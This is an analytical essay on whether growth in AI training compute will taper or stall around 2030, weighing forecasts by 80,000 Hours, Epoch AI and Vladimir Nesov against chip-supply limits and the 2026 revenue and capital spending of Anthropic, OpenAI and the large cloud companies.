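# Will AI compute growth taper or stall around 2030?

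## The argument for a slowdown after 2030 and the objection to it

Compute is the computing power used to build and run AI systems. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which uses a dataset of over 500 large AI machines, estimates that the compute used to train the most notable models has grown 4.1x a year since 2010. At that rate, compute grows more than a millionfold in a decade. Much of the progress in AI since 2010 came from these larger machines.

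According to the scaling-window argument, this trend means that artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that does almost all cognitive tasks better than humans, will arrive either by about 2030 or much later, because the inputs to AI progress cannot keep growing at current rates after 2030. The main objection is that growth must slow but will do so gradually, which would leave AI developers with much more compute in the 2030s than "by 2030 or much later" suggests.

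### The argument in steps

The fullest current statement of the argument is *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, published by the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours in March 2025 and updated in October 2026. It starts from two causes of AI progress, more compute and better algorithms. More compute lets developers train models with more parameters on more data, and each tenfold increase in compute has so far brought a steady gain across many tests. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed to reach the same performance by about ten times every two years.

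Both causes depend on inputs that have grown exponentially. 80,000 Hours breaks the growth in training compute into three factors: spending rose 2.5x a year, chips became 1.3x faster a year, and a better fit between chips and AI work added roughly another 1.3x. Together these give about 4.2x a year, and spending is by far the largest factor. Algorithmic progress needs an ever larger research workforce to continue at a constant rate, because each discovery makes the next one harder. OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 by March 2025.

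Cost limits how far AI compute can grow. Large technology companies already spend tens of billions of dollars on clusters that, in 2028, could train a model with 100 times the compute of GPT-4. A further hundredfold increase would cost trillions. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), from the research institute Epoch AI, estimates that capital expenditure (capex) on AI, which covers chips, data centres and their power supply, is already heading for an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, or almost 1% of gross world product.

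Chip supply may limit growth more than money does. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes all the leading AI chips, and for years their output could grow much faster than total chip production because they took over capacity from mobile phones. AI chips now fill around half of TSMC's most advanced capacity. After one more doubling, growth would depend on new factories, which need lithography machines from a single Dutch company, ASML. 80,000 Hours thinks that from 2029 ASML, even at full capacity, might support only 20% more chips each year. With chips improving by 30% a year, compute would then grow by about 50% a year. The 20% figure deserves some caution because it relies on remarks the chip analyst Dylan Patel made in an interview and on a similar forecast by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

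The last two limits are electricity and people. If chip sales stayed at their current level, AI chips would use 4% or more of US electricity by 2028, and another tenfold increase would take 40% or more. A research workforce that has to double every one to three years eventually runs out of talented people to hire. 80,000 Hours expects this to become a constraint in the early 2030s, somewhat later than the limits on compute.

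80,000 Hours concludes from these limits that if AI capable of contributing to AI research has not arrived by 2028–2032, the annual probability of its discovery "decreases substantially". Such AI would be a step on the way to AGI. If AI could replace researchers, or earn enough to pay for its own expansion, it would lift the limits, and progress could continue or accelerate. The argument therefore predicts a slowdown only if such AI does not arrive in time. Transformative AI could still arrive after a slowdown, and 80,000 Hours puts very roughly 30% on a medium scenario in which it arrives before 2036.

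Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, made a sharper version of the argument in June 2025 (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2025). He wrote "It's either this decade or bust", then qualified this: "Not really bust, more like lower marginal probability per year". His reasoning is much the same. Training compute has grown more than 4x a year, and neither chips, nor power, nor the share of GDP that goes into training can sustain that beyond the decade. After 2030, progress has to come mostly from algorithms, where researchers will already have made the easy discoveries, so "the yearly probability of AGI craters." Yet in the same post, he gives even odds that AI will learn on the job as well as a human does by 2032, so he still expects a lot to be possible after 2030.

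### What is growing, and how fast

People on both sides of this dispute quote growth rates between 2x and 12x a year, often for different things.

Training compute is the number of calculations, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), used to train one model. Epoch AI estimated that the largest run it knew of, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5×10²⁶ FLOP. Companies have disclosed little about their closed models since early 2025, so the true record is probably higher. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* puts growth in training compute for frontier language models at 5x a year, or 0.7 orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Forecasters like this unit because it can be added across years. Two years of growth at 0.7 make 1.4 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 25.

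The compute stock is the total computing power of all AI chips in operation. Because chips differ, Epoch AI counts them in H100-equivalents, dividing each chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by that of the H100, the Nvidia chip that was most common in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* calls this an imperfect proxy because real performance can differ from the specifications on paper. By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold a total of about 20 million H100-equivalents, triple the total a year earlier. Epoch AI estimates that about 12 to 16 million of these were running.

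Growth in annual chip output, the computing power that each year's new chips add to the stock, has already slowed once. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter grew at roughly 6x a year in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, and has grown at about 2.5x a year since 2024. There are hints of a further slowdown since then, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between two generations of Nvidia chips.

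The stock of chips is easily confused with annual output, but if output stopped growing, the growth rate of the stock would fall only gradually. A stock that tripled to 20 million in 2025 must have gained about 13 million that year. If output then stayed at 13 million a year, the stock would still grow by about 67% in the first year, 40% in the second and 29% in the third, ignoring chips that wear out.

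Training compute has grown faster than the world's stock of AI compute because developers have devoted a rising share of the stock to training. OpenAI and Anthropic are also using a rising share of the world's operational AI compute, together perhaps 15–20% at the end of 2025. Epoch AI gives a simple example in which two companies start with 20% of the total and quadruple their compute every year while the world's stock triples. Within five years they hold about 80% of the stock, and after that their compute can grow barely faster than the stock does. This makes a slowdown at the frontier likely even if the chip industry stays on trend. It is one of the more solid parts of the scaling-window argument, since no share can exceed 100%.

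The largest numbers in the debate are for effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. 80,000 Hours multiplies 4x annual growth in physical compute by a 3x annual gain from algorithms to get 12x, or about 1.1 orders of magnitude a year.

### Stall or taper

Here, a stall means that compute growth falls to near zero within a year or two, and a taper means that the yearly growth rate declines over several years but stays clearly above zero. "This decade or bust" sounds like a prediction of a stall, so showing that growth will taper may seem to refute it.

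But the careful proponents predict slower growth, not a stall. 80,000 Hours writes that "Progress won't suddenly halt" and expects it to slow gradually. Vladimir Nesov's *Slowdown After 2028* (2025) projects that compute will still grow 1.4x a year once spending stops rising, because a dollar buys more computing power each year. Epoch AI considers the present scaling of compute unsustainable "unless the world fundamentally changes soon" but sees no reason to expect a wall in 2029, because the stock of compute would keep growing for years, chips would keep improving, and companies can go on doing research with a fixed amount of compute.

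Much of the dispute is therefore about growth rates. The table shows the main rates in orders of magnitude and how long each takes to produce a tenfold increase.

| Growth per year | Orders of magnitude per year | Years to grow tenfold | Where the rate comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5x | 0.70 | 1.4 | Training compute of frontier language models, Epoch AI |
| 3x | 0.48 | 2.1 | Total compute for training and running AI at present, 80,000 Hours |
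| 2.5x | 0.40 | 2.5 | New chip compute since 2024, Epoch AI |
| 1.5x | 0.18 | 5.7 | Compute from 2029 if ASML sets the pace, 80,000 Hours |
| 1.4x | 0.15 | 6.8 | Compute if spending stops rising, Nesov |

If AI compute grew by 40% or 50% a year, which would be very fast in almost any other industry, frontier developers would need six or seven years to achieve an increase that now takes them about a year and a half.

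The debate tends to mix three questions, one of which is how low growth falls. The two slow rates in the table are close, although one comes from a limit on machines and the other from a limit on money. A commenter on Nesov's essay, reasoning from chip production, arrived at 1.56x a year. Small differences in the annual rate compound, though. Ten years at 1.4x multiply compute by 29, and ten years at 2x by about 1,000. An objector who wants the 2030s to resemble the 2020s has to defend a rate near 2x.

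How quickly growth falls is separate from how far it falls, and "stall" and "taper" don't cover every case. A drop from 3x to 1.4x in a single year would be too abrupt for a taper and would end too high for a stall. The speed of the fall can matter as much as the final growth rate. In a hypothetical case where growth falls to 1.4x at once and stays there for seven years, compute rises about tenfold. If growth instead steps down through 3x, 2.6x, 2.3x, 2x, 1.8x and 1.6x before reaching 1.4x in the seventh year, compute rises about 145-fold, even though the final growth rate is the same.

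The argument's least obvious premise concerns the chance of AGI. 80,000 Hours holds that more powerful AI is most likely to be discovered while the compute and labour behind it are growing fastest. If that is right, a taper also lowers the yearly chance of AGI, though more gently than a stall, so the objection changes the shape of the decline without removing it. The argument is less persuasive to someone who thinks the amount of compute matters more than its growth, because the amount keeps rising under a taper.

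AI progress also doesn't closely track compute growth. 80,000 Hours estimates that with compute growing 50% a year, progress that used to take two years would take three to five, and that if growth in the research workforce also slowed dramatically, it might take five to seven. A rough calculation using effective compute gives results in the same ranges. Two years of growth at 12x a year is about 2.2 orders of magnitude. With compute growing 1.5x a year and algorithms still contributing 3x, the same growth takes 3.3 years; if algorithms slow to 1.5x too, it takes 6.1. How much progress slows therefore depends in good part on what happens to algorithms when compute slows. Progress would probably also slow later than compute does. Another commenter on Nesov's essay expects that if compute scaling slows greatly by 2029, AI progress will not be obviously slower until 2031 or 2032, partly because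 companies take time to learn to use the compute they already have.

The scaling-window argument could fail at several points. AI revenue may grow fast enough to pay for trillions of dollars of investment. AI may also speed up economic growth, so that the same share of a larger economy buys more compute. Manufacturers may bring new chip, packaging and memory capacity online in the 2030s, and utilities and data-centre builders may add power. Developers may train one model across many sites, which would ease the limits on any single site. Hardware may keep getting cheaper, so that even flat budgets buy more compute. And even if compute grows more slowly, steady exponential growth may keep the yearly chance of AGI from falling as the argument predicts.

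## How fast compute grows if spending stops rising

Four factors determine how much compute goes into a training run:

training compute = spending × price-performance × share of chips used × training time

Spending is the money invested in AI chips and the data centres that house them. Price-performance is the computing power each inflation-adjusted dollar buys, so multiplying the two gives total computing power, in FLOP per second. The share of chips used is the fraction of that total used for a single training run, and training time is how long the run lasts. Yearly growth factors also multiply, so if spending grows 2.5x a year and price-performance 1.4x, while the share and training time stay the same, training compute grows 3.5x a year.

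The equation is true by definition, so it can't predict anything on its own. It is useful because some of its factors are limited. No run can use more than 100% of the chips, and few developers would wait many years for one to finish. Spending has no fixed limit, but it can't outgrow the economy forever. If these three factors stop growing, compute can grow only as fast as price-performance improves.

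### Nesov's calculation

Vladimir Nesov's *Slowdown After 2028* applies this reasoning to the largest training systems, the clusters of chips that each train one model. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022 on about 24,000 Nvidia A100 chips, with a combined peak of 7.2×10¹⁸ operations a second. By 2024 the leading clusters had about 100,000 H100s and a peak of 10²⁰. In May 2025, Nesov expected OpenAI's Abilene site to reach about 1.1×10²¹ in 2026, using 400,000 to 500,000 of Nvidia's next-generation Blackwell chips. That would be roughly a 160-fold increase in four years, or 3.55x a year.

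Most of this growth came from spending. The 2024 clusters cost $4–5 billion each in total, not just for chips, and Nesov estimated Abilene at $22–28 billion, so the cost of a leading cluster was growing about 2.35x a year. Over the same two years, the price of a given amount of computing power fell by about half, so price-performance improved about 1.42x a year, close to the longer-run trend of 1.39x. Multiplying the two rates gives about 3.3x a year, a little less than 3.55x because growth was faster between 2022 and 2024.

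If costs kept rising at that pace, the leading system would cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. Nesov considers the 2028 figure "borderline plausible" and thinks the 2030 figure probably can't happen unless AI is much more capable by then. The 2030 system would cost more than three quarters of the world's yearly AI capex at the 2026 rate. In the comments under his essay, Nesov infers from today's technology giants that a product mildly useful to everyone in the world earns on the order of $100 billion a year, which would limit spending. AI that could do people's jobs would draw on a labour market worth tens of trillions of dollars, so his limit applies only if AI doesn't get much better than it was in 2025.

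On this path, the leading system's compute grows about 2,000-fold between 2022 and 2028. Then spending stops rising, and growth falls to the 1.4x a year that comes from improving price-performance. At that rate, the next 2,000-fold increase takes about 22 years, until 2050.

The trend before the slowdown has held up fairly well so far. Epoch AI finds that the record for the largest AI data centre by computing capacity has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or about 3.3x a year. Individual sites deviate from the trend quite a bit. Epoch AI estimates that the New Carlisle campus, where Amazon supplies compute to Anthropic, has about 700,000 H100-equivalents at a capital cost of $35 billion. That is less compute for more money than Nesov had expected at Abilene.

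### An estimate from chip supply

The most detailed reply to Nesov's essay on the forum LessWrong came from a user called romeo, who writes there as a co-author of *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress. The reply starts from the supply of chips, multiplying computing power per square millimetre of chip by the total area of AI chips produced, the share of those chips in one training run, and the training time. For the three years from 2025, romeo put growth in the first three factors at 1.35x, 1.65x and 1.5x a year, which together give about 3.3x a year, nearly the same as Nesov's figure.

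The two methods differ more about what happens later. In romeo's model, the share of chips eventually stops growing because a share can't keep rising. Growth in chip output falls to about 1.3x a year once AI has used up TSMC's spare capacity and further growth depends on new factories. With hardware efficiency growing 1.2x a year, compute then grows about 1.56x a year. In 2025 romeo thought AI used only 5–10% of TSMC's leading production lines, but 80,000 Hours now puts it at around half of the most advanced capacity, so much of the one-off gain from using spare capacity may already have happened.

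At first romeo suspected that chipmakers' profits explained the gap between 1.4x and 1.56x, since Nvidia would have to cut its prices in a market that had stopped growing. Nesov replied that an H100 in a large cluster costs about $49,000 in total, including about $34,000 for the server. Even if 90% of the server's price were profit, removing all of it would cut the total by about 60%. That could happen only once, and it would shorten the 22 years by 2.8. It might also happen before 2029, which would speed up growth this decade and make the later slowdown look worse.

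Nesov did revise his estimate to allow for growth in spending, however. The largest projects of the dot-com boom cost $19–26 billion in 2025 dollars, and 25 years later the biggest technology companies could each afford about $80 billion of capex a year, three to four times as much. If the largest AI companies of 2050 can likewise each spend $420 billion a year, three times the $140 billion of the late 2020s, and a training system takes two years' capex, the leading system of 2050 would cost $840 billion. That is six times the cost of the 2028 system, and a sixfold increase equals about five years of growth at 1.4x a year. Nesov therefore moved his date for the second 2,000-fold increase from 2050 to 2045.

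With this change, the two methods give almost the same growth rate, as romeo pointed out. If chip output grows 1.3x a year and efficiency grows 1.2x, compute grows about 1.55x a year. It grows at about the same rate if investment grows 1.1x and price-performance grows 1.4x. At 1.55x a year, a 2,000-fold increase starting in 2028 takes a little over 17 years, so it is also reached in 2045.

This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Nesov's correction rests on one historical comparison and he already knew the other estimate when he made it during the discussion. Also, romeo was not confident in the 1.3x and suggested that both factors could easily be 1.2x, which would give 1.44x a year and move the date back to about 2049. Still, neither set of assumptions easily gives growth anywhere near 2x a year.

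The two also expect different paths to 2045. Nesov expects "wailing and gnashing of teeth" in the early 2030s, with many AI companies bankrupt or irrelevant, and then faster growth from a lower base, rather than a smooth 10% annual rise in investment. An average of 1.55x over 17 years could therefore include several years in which the leading systems hardly grow. Both dates also depend on there being no transformative advance in AI before 2045. Nesov says he doesn't particularly expect one but can't rule it out.

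### Why flat spending still adds compute

Nesov's growth rate falls to 1.4x immediately because he tracks the cost of a single cluster. If each new flagship cluster costs as much as the last one, it improves only as much as its chips do. Growth in the world's total compute stock slows more gradually. This would be true even if annual chip output stopped growing, and here each year's batch of chips is also 1.4 times as powerful as the one before.

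Suppose the stock of compute has been tripling every year and now stands at 1. It was one third a year ago, so chips added since then contributed two thirds. If spending then freezes but the same money buys 1.4 times as much compute each year, next year's chips add 2/3 × 1.4, or 0.93, and the stock grows 1.93x. The following year's chips add 1.31 to a stock of 1.93, for growth of 1.68x. The table continues the calculation and repeats it for cases where owners retire chips after six years or after five.

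| Year after the freeze | Growth if chips never retire | Growth if chips last six years | Growth if chips last five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.93x | 1.93x | 1.93x |
| 2 | 1.68x | 1.67x | 1.67x |
| 3 | 1.56x | 1.56x | 1.55x |
| 4 | 1.51x | 1.49x | 1.47x |
| 5 | 1.47x | 1.45x | 1.40x |
| 6 | 1.45x | 1.40x | 1.40x |
| Total over ten years | 66-fold | 59-fold | 55-fold |

Chip retirement hardly matters in the first years, because chips in their fifth year of service make up less than 1% of a stock that triples annually. It starts to matter when the large batches bought at the end of the boom wear out. Growth then settles at 1.4x, whereas without retirement it would approach that rate without reaching it.

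By the definitions used here, this is a taper, but it still leaves compute far below the old trend. If growth had dropped to 1.4x a year immediately, the stock would have grown 29-fold in ten years. The gradual decline roughly doubles that, while continued tripling each year would have multiplied the stock by 59,000.

Even a crash in spending wouldn't easily stall compute growth. If spending halves in the first year and stays at that level, and chips last five years, the stock of compute still grows 1.46x, 1.43x, 1.40x and 1.36x in the first four years. Growth dips to 1.28x in the fifth year, when the largest batch of chips from the boom retires, and then returns to 1.4x a year. A company that goes bankrupt may stop training models, but its chips would still work and someone else could buy them.

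A stall becomes much more likely if price-performance also stops improving. Benjamin_Todd, a LessWrong user who wrote *The case for AGI by 2030*, raised this possibility in a comment on Nesov's essay. Chipmakers have had to spend exponentially more on research to keep hardware improving at a steady rate. If total spending on chips levels off, their research budgets probably will too, and Todd thinks hardware gains might then drop to near zero. In the example with five-year chips, the stock would grow 1.66x in the first year after the freeze, 1.39x in the second, 1.26x in the third and 1.15x in the fourth. From the fifth year it would stop growing, because new chips would only replace old ones.

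Nesov replied that he uses 1.4x as an anchor and isn't especially confident in it. Improvements in chipmaking take many years to reach the market, so some of what the industry learns from the 2022–2030 boom may only show up in the 2030s. He also doubts that spending would go completely flat, since wider use of existing AI could sustain growth for years. Todd conceded that makers of mobile phones and other devices might pay for enough research to keep transistors improving. Todd's objection is still a problem for any forecast that holds one factor fixed and leaves the others on trend, because price-performance depends partly on spending.

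### The limit on leading labs' share of the world's compute

All these calculations assume that a frontier company's share of the world's chips stays constant after the slowdown, but so far a rising share has added to compute growth at the frontier. When romeo included the rising share in the supply model, Nesov objected that one company's fraction of the global chip market meant little for its budget unless the fraction was "running towards the extremes", which he didn't see happening.

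In an Epoch AI example modelled on OpenAI and Anthropic, two companies quadruple their compute every year while the world's stock of compute triples. Their combined share of that stock rises from 20% to 84% in five years. They can't quadruple their compute again in the sixth year, because that would take more chips than exist.

The limit would come sooner if the chip industry slowed first. Epoch AI reports that the computing power of newly sold chips has recently grown 2.5x a year. If that continues, growth in the world's stock of AI compute would gradually slow from 3x a year towards 2.5x. Two companies that started with 20% of the stock and kept quadrupling their compute each year would then need more than all of it in the fourth year.

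More competitors also use up the headroom faster. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives updated estimates for five labs at the end of 2025: about 1.7 million H100-equivalents for OpenAI, 1.6 million for Google DeepMind, 1.2 million for Anthropic, 1 million for Meta Superintelligence Labs and 0.6 million for SpaceXAI. The total, about 6.1 million, is 38–51% of the 12 to 16 million that were probably running worldwide. If all five grew a third faster than the world total, they would reach 100% of it in roughly two to three and a half years. That assumption is very uncertain, because only OpenAI has disclosed its capacity over several years. OpenAI's computing power grew about 17-fold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025.

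These estimates are rough. The estimate for Google DeepMind ranges from 1 million to 2.5 million, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) notes that how third-party products are counted, such as OpenAI models that Microsoft runs for its own customers, can change the figures for OpenAI and Anthropic by around 10–25%. Errors of this size don't change the conclusion much, because when a share grows by a third every year, a 25% error in the starting point moves the date when it reaches the limit by about nine months.

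A lab's growth rate is the growth of its share multiplied by the growth of the world's compute stock, so a leading lab can slow more sharply than the world does. Suppose the leading labs' shares stop growing in the same year that world spending stops rising. The world's growth falls from 3x to 1.93x, and the labs' growth falls from 4x to 1.93x. In orders of magnitude, the world loses two fifths of its growth rate and the labs lose more than half. Even if the world kept growing at 3x, the labs would slow from 4x to 3x once they could no longer increase their share.

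If spending freezes early, while the labs still have a small share of total compute, their compute can grow faster than the total. If their share kept growing by a third a year, their compute would grow about 2.6x in the first year of the freeze. Gaining that share could be expensive, because cloud companies have already committed much of the remaining compute in long contracts, but it is possible. Anthropic has agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2.

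Labs also have some room to increase training compute with the chips they already have. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI divided its compute in 2025 roughly evenly between research and serving users, and that most of its research compute in 2024 went to experiments, so only a small part went to the final training runs that count as training compute. A lab that wanted one much larger model could shift chips to it from experiments, though it would presumably make slower progress on algorithms. Labs could also train for longer. Nesov assumes runs of 3.5 months and expects them to lengthen once new systems stop arriving so quickly. Doubling the length of a run doubles its training compute, which equals about two years of growth at 1.4x per year. These gains eventually run out, as do those from taking a rising share of the world's chips.

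Something similar may have happened before. Epoch AI analysed models released up to May 2024 and found that growth in the compute of the largest models slowed around 2018, to about 4.2x a year. One plausible explanation, though Epoch AI isn't confident in it, is that researchers had been running experiments that were small for the available hardware, so they could scale up quickly until training runs needed large dedicated clusters. Language models are a clearer case. The compute of the largest ones grew very fast from a low starting point until around mid-2020, when they had caught up with the largest models of other kinds and growth slowed to about 5x a year. Growth was still rapid after both slowdowns because spending could keep rising, which may not be possible in the 2030s.

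Once the top labs have used up the headroom, their compute can keep growing 4x a year only if the whole industry's does too. Epoch AI calculates that this would require world capex to more than double every year. With price-performance improving 1.4x a year, capex would have to grow about 2.9x annually. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, it would pass $8 trillion in 2029 and $23 trillion in 2030, more than a fifth of today's gross world product. Epoch AI thinks this is feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth. Otherwise, it expects the top labs to slow down, dominate the industry, or both. It doesn't conclude that progress will stop. Even in the example where spending freezes just as the labs run out of headroom, their compute nearly doubles the following year.

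## What company accounts show about revenue and investment

If spending stops rising, compute growth falls towards 1.4x a year. The most direct reply to the scaling-window argument is therefore that AI will earn enough for spending to keep rising. Until recently, outsiders could test this reply only against leaks and announcements. On 26 October 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a US company must publish before it sells shares to the public. It contains the first detailed accounts of a company whose main business is frontier AI.

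### Revenue at OpenAI and Anthropic

Anthropic's revenue was $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025, $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and $17 billion in the third, as Nolan reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). These figures come from the company's amended filing.

OpenAI has not published accounts, so its figures are less certain. The journalist Ed Zitron made its audited results for 2025 public, and the Financial Times verified them. OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion that year, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Two articles report revenue of $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* relies on one unnamed person, and Jin's *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion* relies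 on investor documents that The Wall Street Journal saw.

| Period | Anthropic, from its filings | OpenAI, from leaked accounts and investor reports |
|---|---|---|
| 2025, full year | $4.6 billion | $13.1 billion |
| Third quarter of 2025 | $1.4 billion | about $3.5 billion |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $11.6 billion | about $6.7 billion |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | about $10 billion |

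Together the two companies had about $27 billion in revenue in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of $108 billion and more than five times their revenue a year earlier. The two columns aren't quite comparable because, according to *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026), Anthropic counts sales through cloud partners in its revenue, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some of those sales.

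Quarterly revenue is a better guide than the annualised figures that AI companies often announce, which project revenue from a short recent period over a whole year. In October 2026 OpenAI gave an annualised figure of about $50 billion. That was $20 billion less than it had told investors a month earlier, according to *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026).

Anthropic's quarterly revenue growth fell from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. If growth held at 47% a quarter, revenue would still multiply by 4.7 in a year, but nobody knows whether it will. Williams (2026), in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*, calls the reason for the slowdown the biggest open question about the company's finances. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, expects growth to pick up again in the fourth quarter.

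### How revenue pays for data centres

A customer's payment goes through several companies before it pays for a data centre. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that in the first half of 2026 Anthropic spent 15 cents of each dollar of revenue on running its models for customers. That left 85% of revenue as gross margin, up from 12% a year earlier. Partner fees and marketing took another 19 cents. Compute for training, research and internal use took at least 36 cents, so most of Anthropic's compute spending went to developing AI rather than running it for customers.

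Anthropic's compute bill has recently grown faster than its revenue. In the second quarter, the company earned $2.08 for each dollar it spent on compute. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* puts the third-quarter compute bill at about $10 billion, which means Anthropic earned about $1.70 per dollar. About $5 billion of the bill was for short-term capacity, which costs significantly more than capacity under long contracts. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million, but would have made a profit without stock-based pay and a large charitable charge.

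OpenAI depends much more on investors. Its adjusted operating loss in the third quarter was $10.9 billion, slightly more than its revenue, so customers covered less than half of its costs.

Both companies rent most of their computing power, and we can estimate a rough price from figures that Epoch AI collected. OpenAI reportedly paid $16 billion for cloud computing in 2025, while its capacity grew from 0.6 to 1.9 gigawatts. If its capacity averaged the midpoint, 1.25 gigawatts, it paid about $13 billion per gigawatt that year. Anthropic's five largest compute contracts will cost an estimated $103 billion a year on average once suppliers have delivered the capacity. At the same price, that would rent about 8 gigawatts, more than five times the 1.4 gigawatts that OpenAI estimated Anthropic had at the end of 2025.

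The rent AI developers pay for computing power becomes revenue for the cloud companies. Google Cloud's revenue more than doubled to $30.7 billion in the third quarter, according to The Business Times' *Alphabet shares fall after revenue miss, cash burn worsens*. Some of this money also appears in the AI developers' accounts. Amazon and Google invest in Anthropic, sell it computing power and resell its models, so adding cloud revenue to Anthropic's revenue would count some payments twice.

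Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta together spent about $410 billion on capex in 2025, according to Financial Times figures. Their plans for 2026 rose from at least $640 billion that January to $720–740 billion in October, as Fitzgerald shows in *Follow the CAPEX* (2026). The table compares these plans with free cash flow, the cash left from a company's operations after capex. Amounts are in billions of dollars.

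| Company | 2026 capex plan, January | 2026 capex plan, October | Capex, first nine months | Free cash flow, third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 220 | 175.7 | −33.5 |
| Alphabet | 175–185 | 195–205 | 132 | −9.1 |
| Microsoft | over 140 (estimate) | 170 | 106 | +18.6 |
| Meta | 115–135 | 135–145 | 83.1 | −2.1 |
| Total | over 640 | 720–740 | 496.7 | about −26 |

The nine-month figures come from *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım*, and the cash flow figures from Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*.

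Alphabet has said only that its capex will increase significantly in 2027. Bank of America expects capex of up to $1.163 trillion across the largest data-centre companies that year, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*. If that estimate covers the same four companies, their capex would grow by about 60% in 2027, after almost 80% in 2026. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, plans capex of $278 billion in 2027, up from $88 billion in 2026.

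The four companies can no longer pay for this growth out of their existing cash flow. In May 2026 Epoch AI observed that capex was taking most of their operating profits. Over the first nine months of the year, their capex grew 93%, while their operating cash flow, the cash their businesses bring in before capex, grew only 24%. They took in $498 billion and spent $497 billion of that on capex, compared with a year earlier, when they had $144 billion left over. Much of this cash comes from advertising, online shopping and office software, so older businesses have been paying for a large part of the AI boom. Alphabet and Meta have saved cash by stopping share buybacks, which cost them more than $66 billion in the same months of 2025, but they can't repeat that saving.

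Further growth in capex therefore requires faster growth in AI revenue, more debt or new shares. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026, and Goldman Sachs expects their debt to grow by another $400 billion in 2027. Chipmakers also help finance their customers. Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom are backing Meta's plan to issue $95 billion of securities, and Nvidia agreed to buy $10 billion of Anthropic's stock. Supplier finance can keep chip sales growing for a while, but if demand falls, chipmakers' sales and investments would shrink together.

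The four companies lost almost $900 billion of market value after publishing their third-quarter results. But three weeks later, Anthropic and its founders raised $81.3 billion in the largest share listing ever, and investors ordered nearly seven times the shares on offer, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Officially Prices Its IPO At $83 A Share In $81.3B Debut*.

### How much revenue $1 trillion of capex requires

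Suppose companies spend $1 trillion a year on AI data centres, and the equipment lasts five years and is then worthless. Its owners want a return of 10% a year on the money they have tied up in it. AI companies that rent the equipment spend 60% of their revenue on compute, close to Anthropic's share in the third quarter, which leaves 40% for staff, marketing, taxes and profit. The example leaves out electricity and upkeep, which would raise the total, and the longer life of buildings, which would lower it.

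If capex stays at $1 trillion a year, each year's equipment loses a fifth of its original value, or $200 billion, annually. After five years, data centres contain five years' worth of equipment, which loses $1 trillion a year in total. Its remaining value averages $2.5 trillion, so a 10% return adds $250 billion. The rent must then be $1.25 trillion a year, which requires revenue of about $2.1 trillion ($1.25 trillion divided by 0.6).

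Less revenue is needed while capex is still growing, because companies bought less equipment in earlier years. If capex has grown 70% a year and reaches $1 trillion for the first time, the equipment loses about $450 billion of value that year, and the return adds about $155 billion to the revenue needed. Revenue of about $1 trillion is then enough.

| Assumptions | Revenue required when capex first reaches $1 trillion | Revenue required after capex has stayed there |
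|---|---|---|
| Chips last five years, compute takes 60% of revenue | $1.0 trillion | $2.1 trillion |
| Chips last three years, compute takes 60% of revenue | $1.3 trillion | $1.9 trillion |
| Chips last five years, compute takes 40% of revenue | $1.5 trillion | $3.1 trillion |

So even if capex levels off at $1 trillion, the revenue required roughly doubles over the next four years in the first case. Companies could build at that level for a year or two in the hope of future revenue, then find they can't afford to continue. A shorter chip life mostly brings the cost forward.

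OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue, at an annual rate of $108 billion, is about a tenth of the lower requirement. The two companies don't have to cover all of it, since much of the world's AI compute runs other services. Meta, for example, earns money from chips that choose which posts and advertisements people see. If the two companies' revenue doubled every year, it would reach $1 trillion in late 2029 and $2.1 trillion, a little under 2% of today's world output, about a year later. If it grew 47% a quarter, it would reach $1 trillion in about a year and a half.

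### Nesov's condition and the revenue of 2026

Nesov expects spending to stop rising by about 2029 if AI stays merely useful, with revenue of around $100 billion a year. When he wrote this in May 2025, Anthropic's revenue was less than $1 billion a quarter. By the third quarter of 2026, the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic had passed an annual rate of $100 billion. Neither company had reached that rate alone, but another quarter of 47% growth would take Anthropic from $68 billion to almost exactly $100 billion.

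Under the same assumptions about chip life and margin, the $140 billion system that Nesov projects for 2028 would cost about $35 billion a year and require about $58 billion of annual revenue. Anthropic already earns more than that, but no company can devote all its compute to one system. If the system took a third of the compute budget, Anthropic would need $175 billion a year, or 2.6 times its third-quarter rate. On the same basis, the $770 billion system projected for 2030 would require about $960 billion a year. To earn that much by late 2030, Anthropic would have to nearly double its revenue every year for four years.

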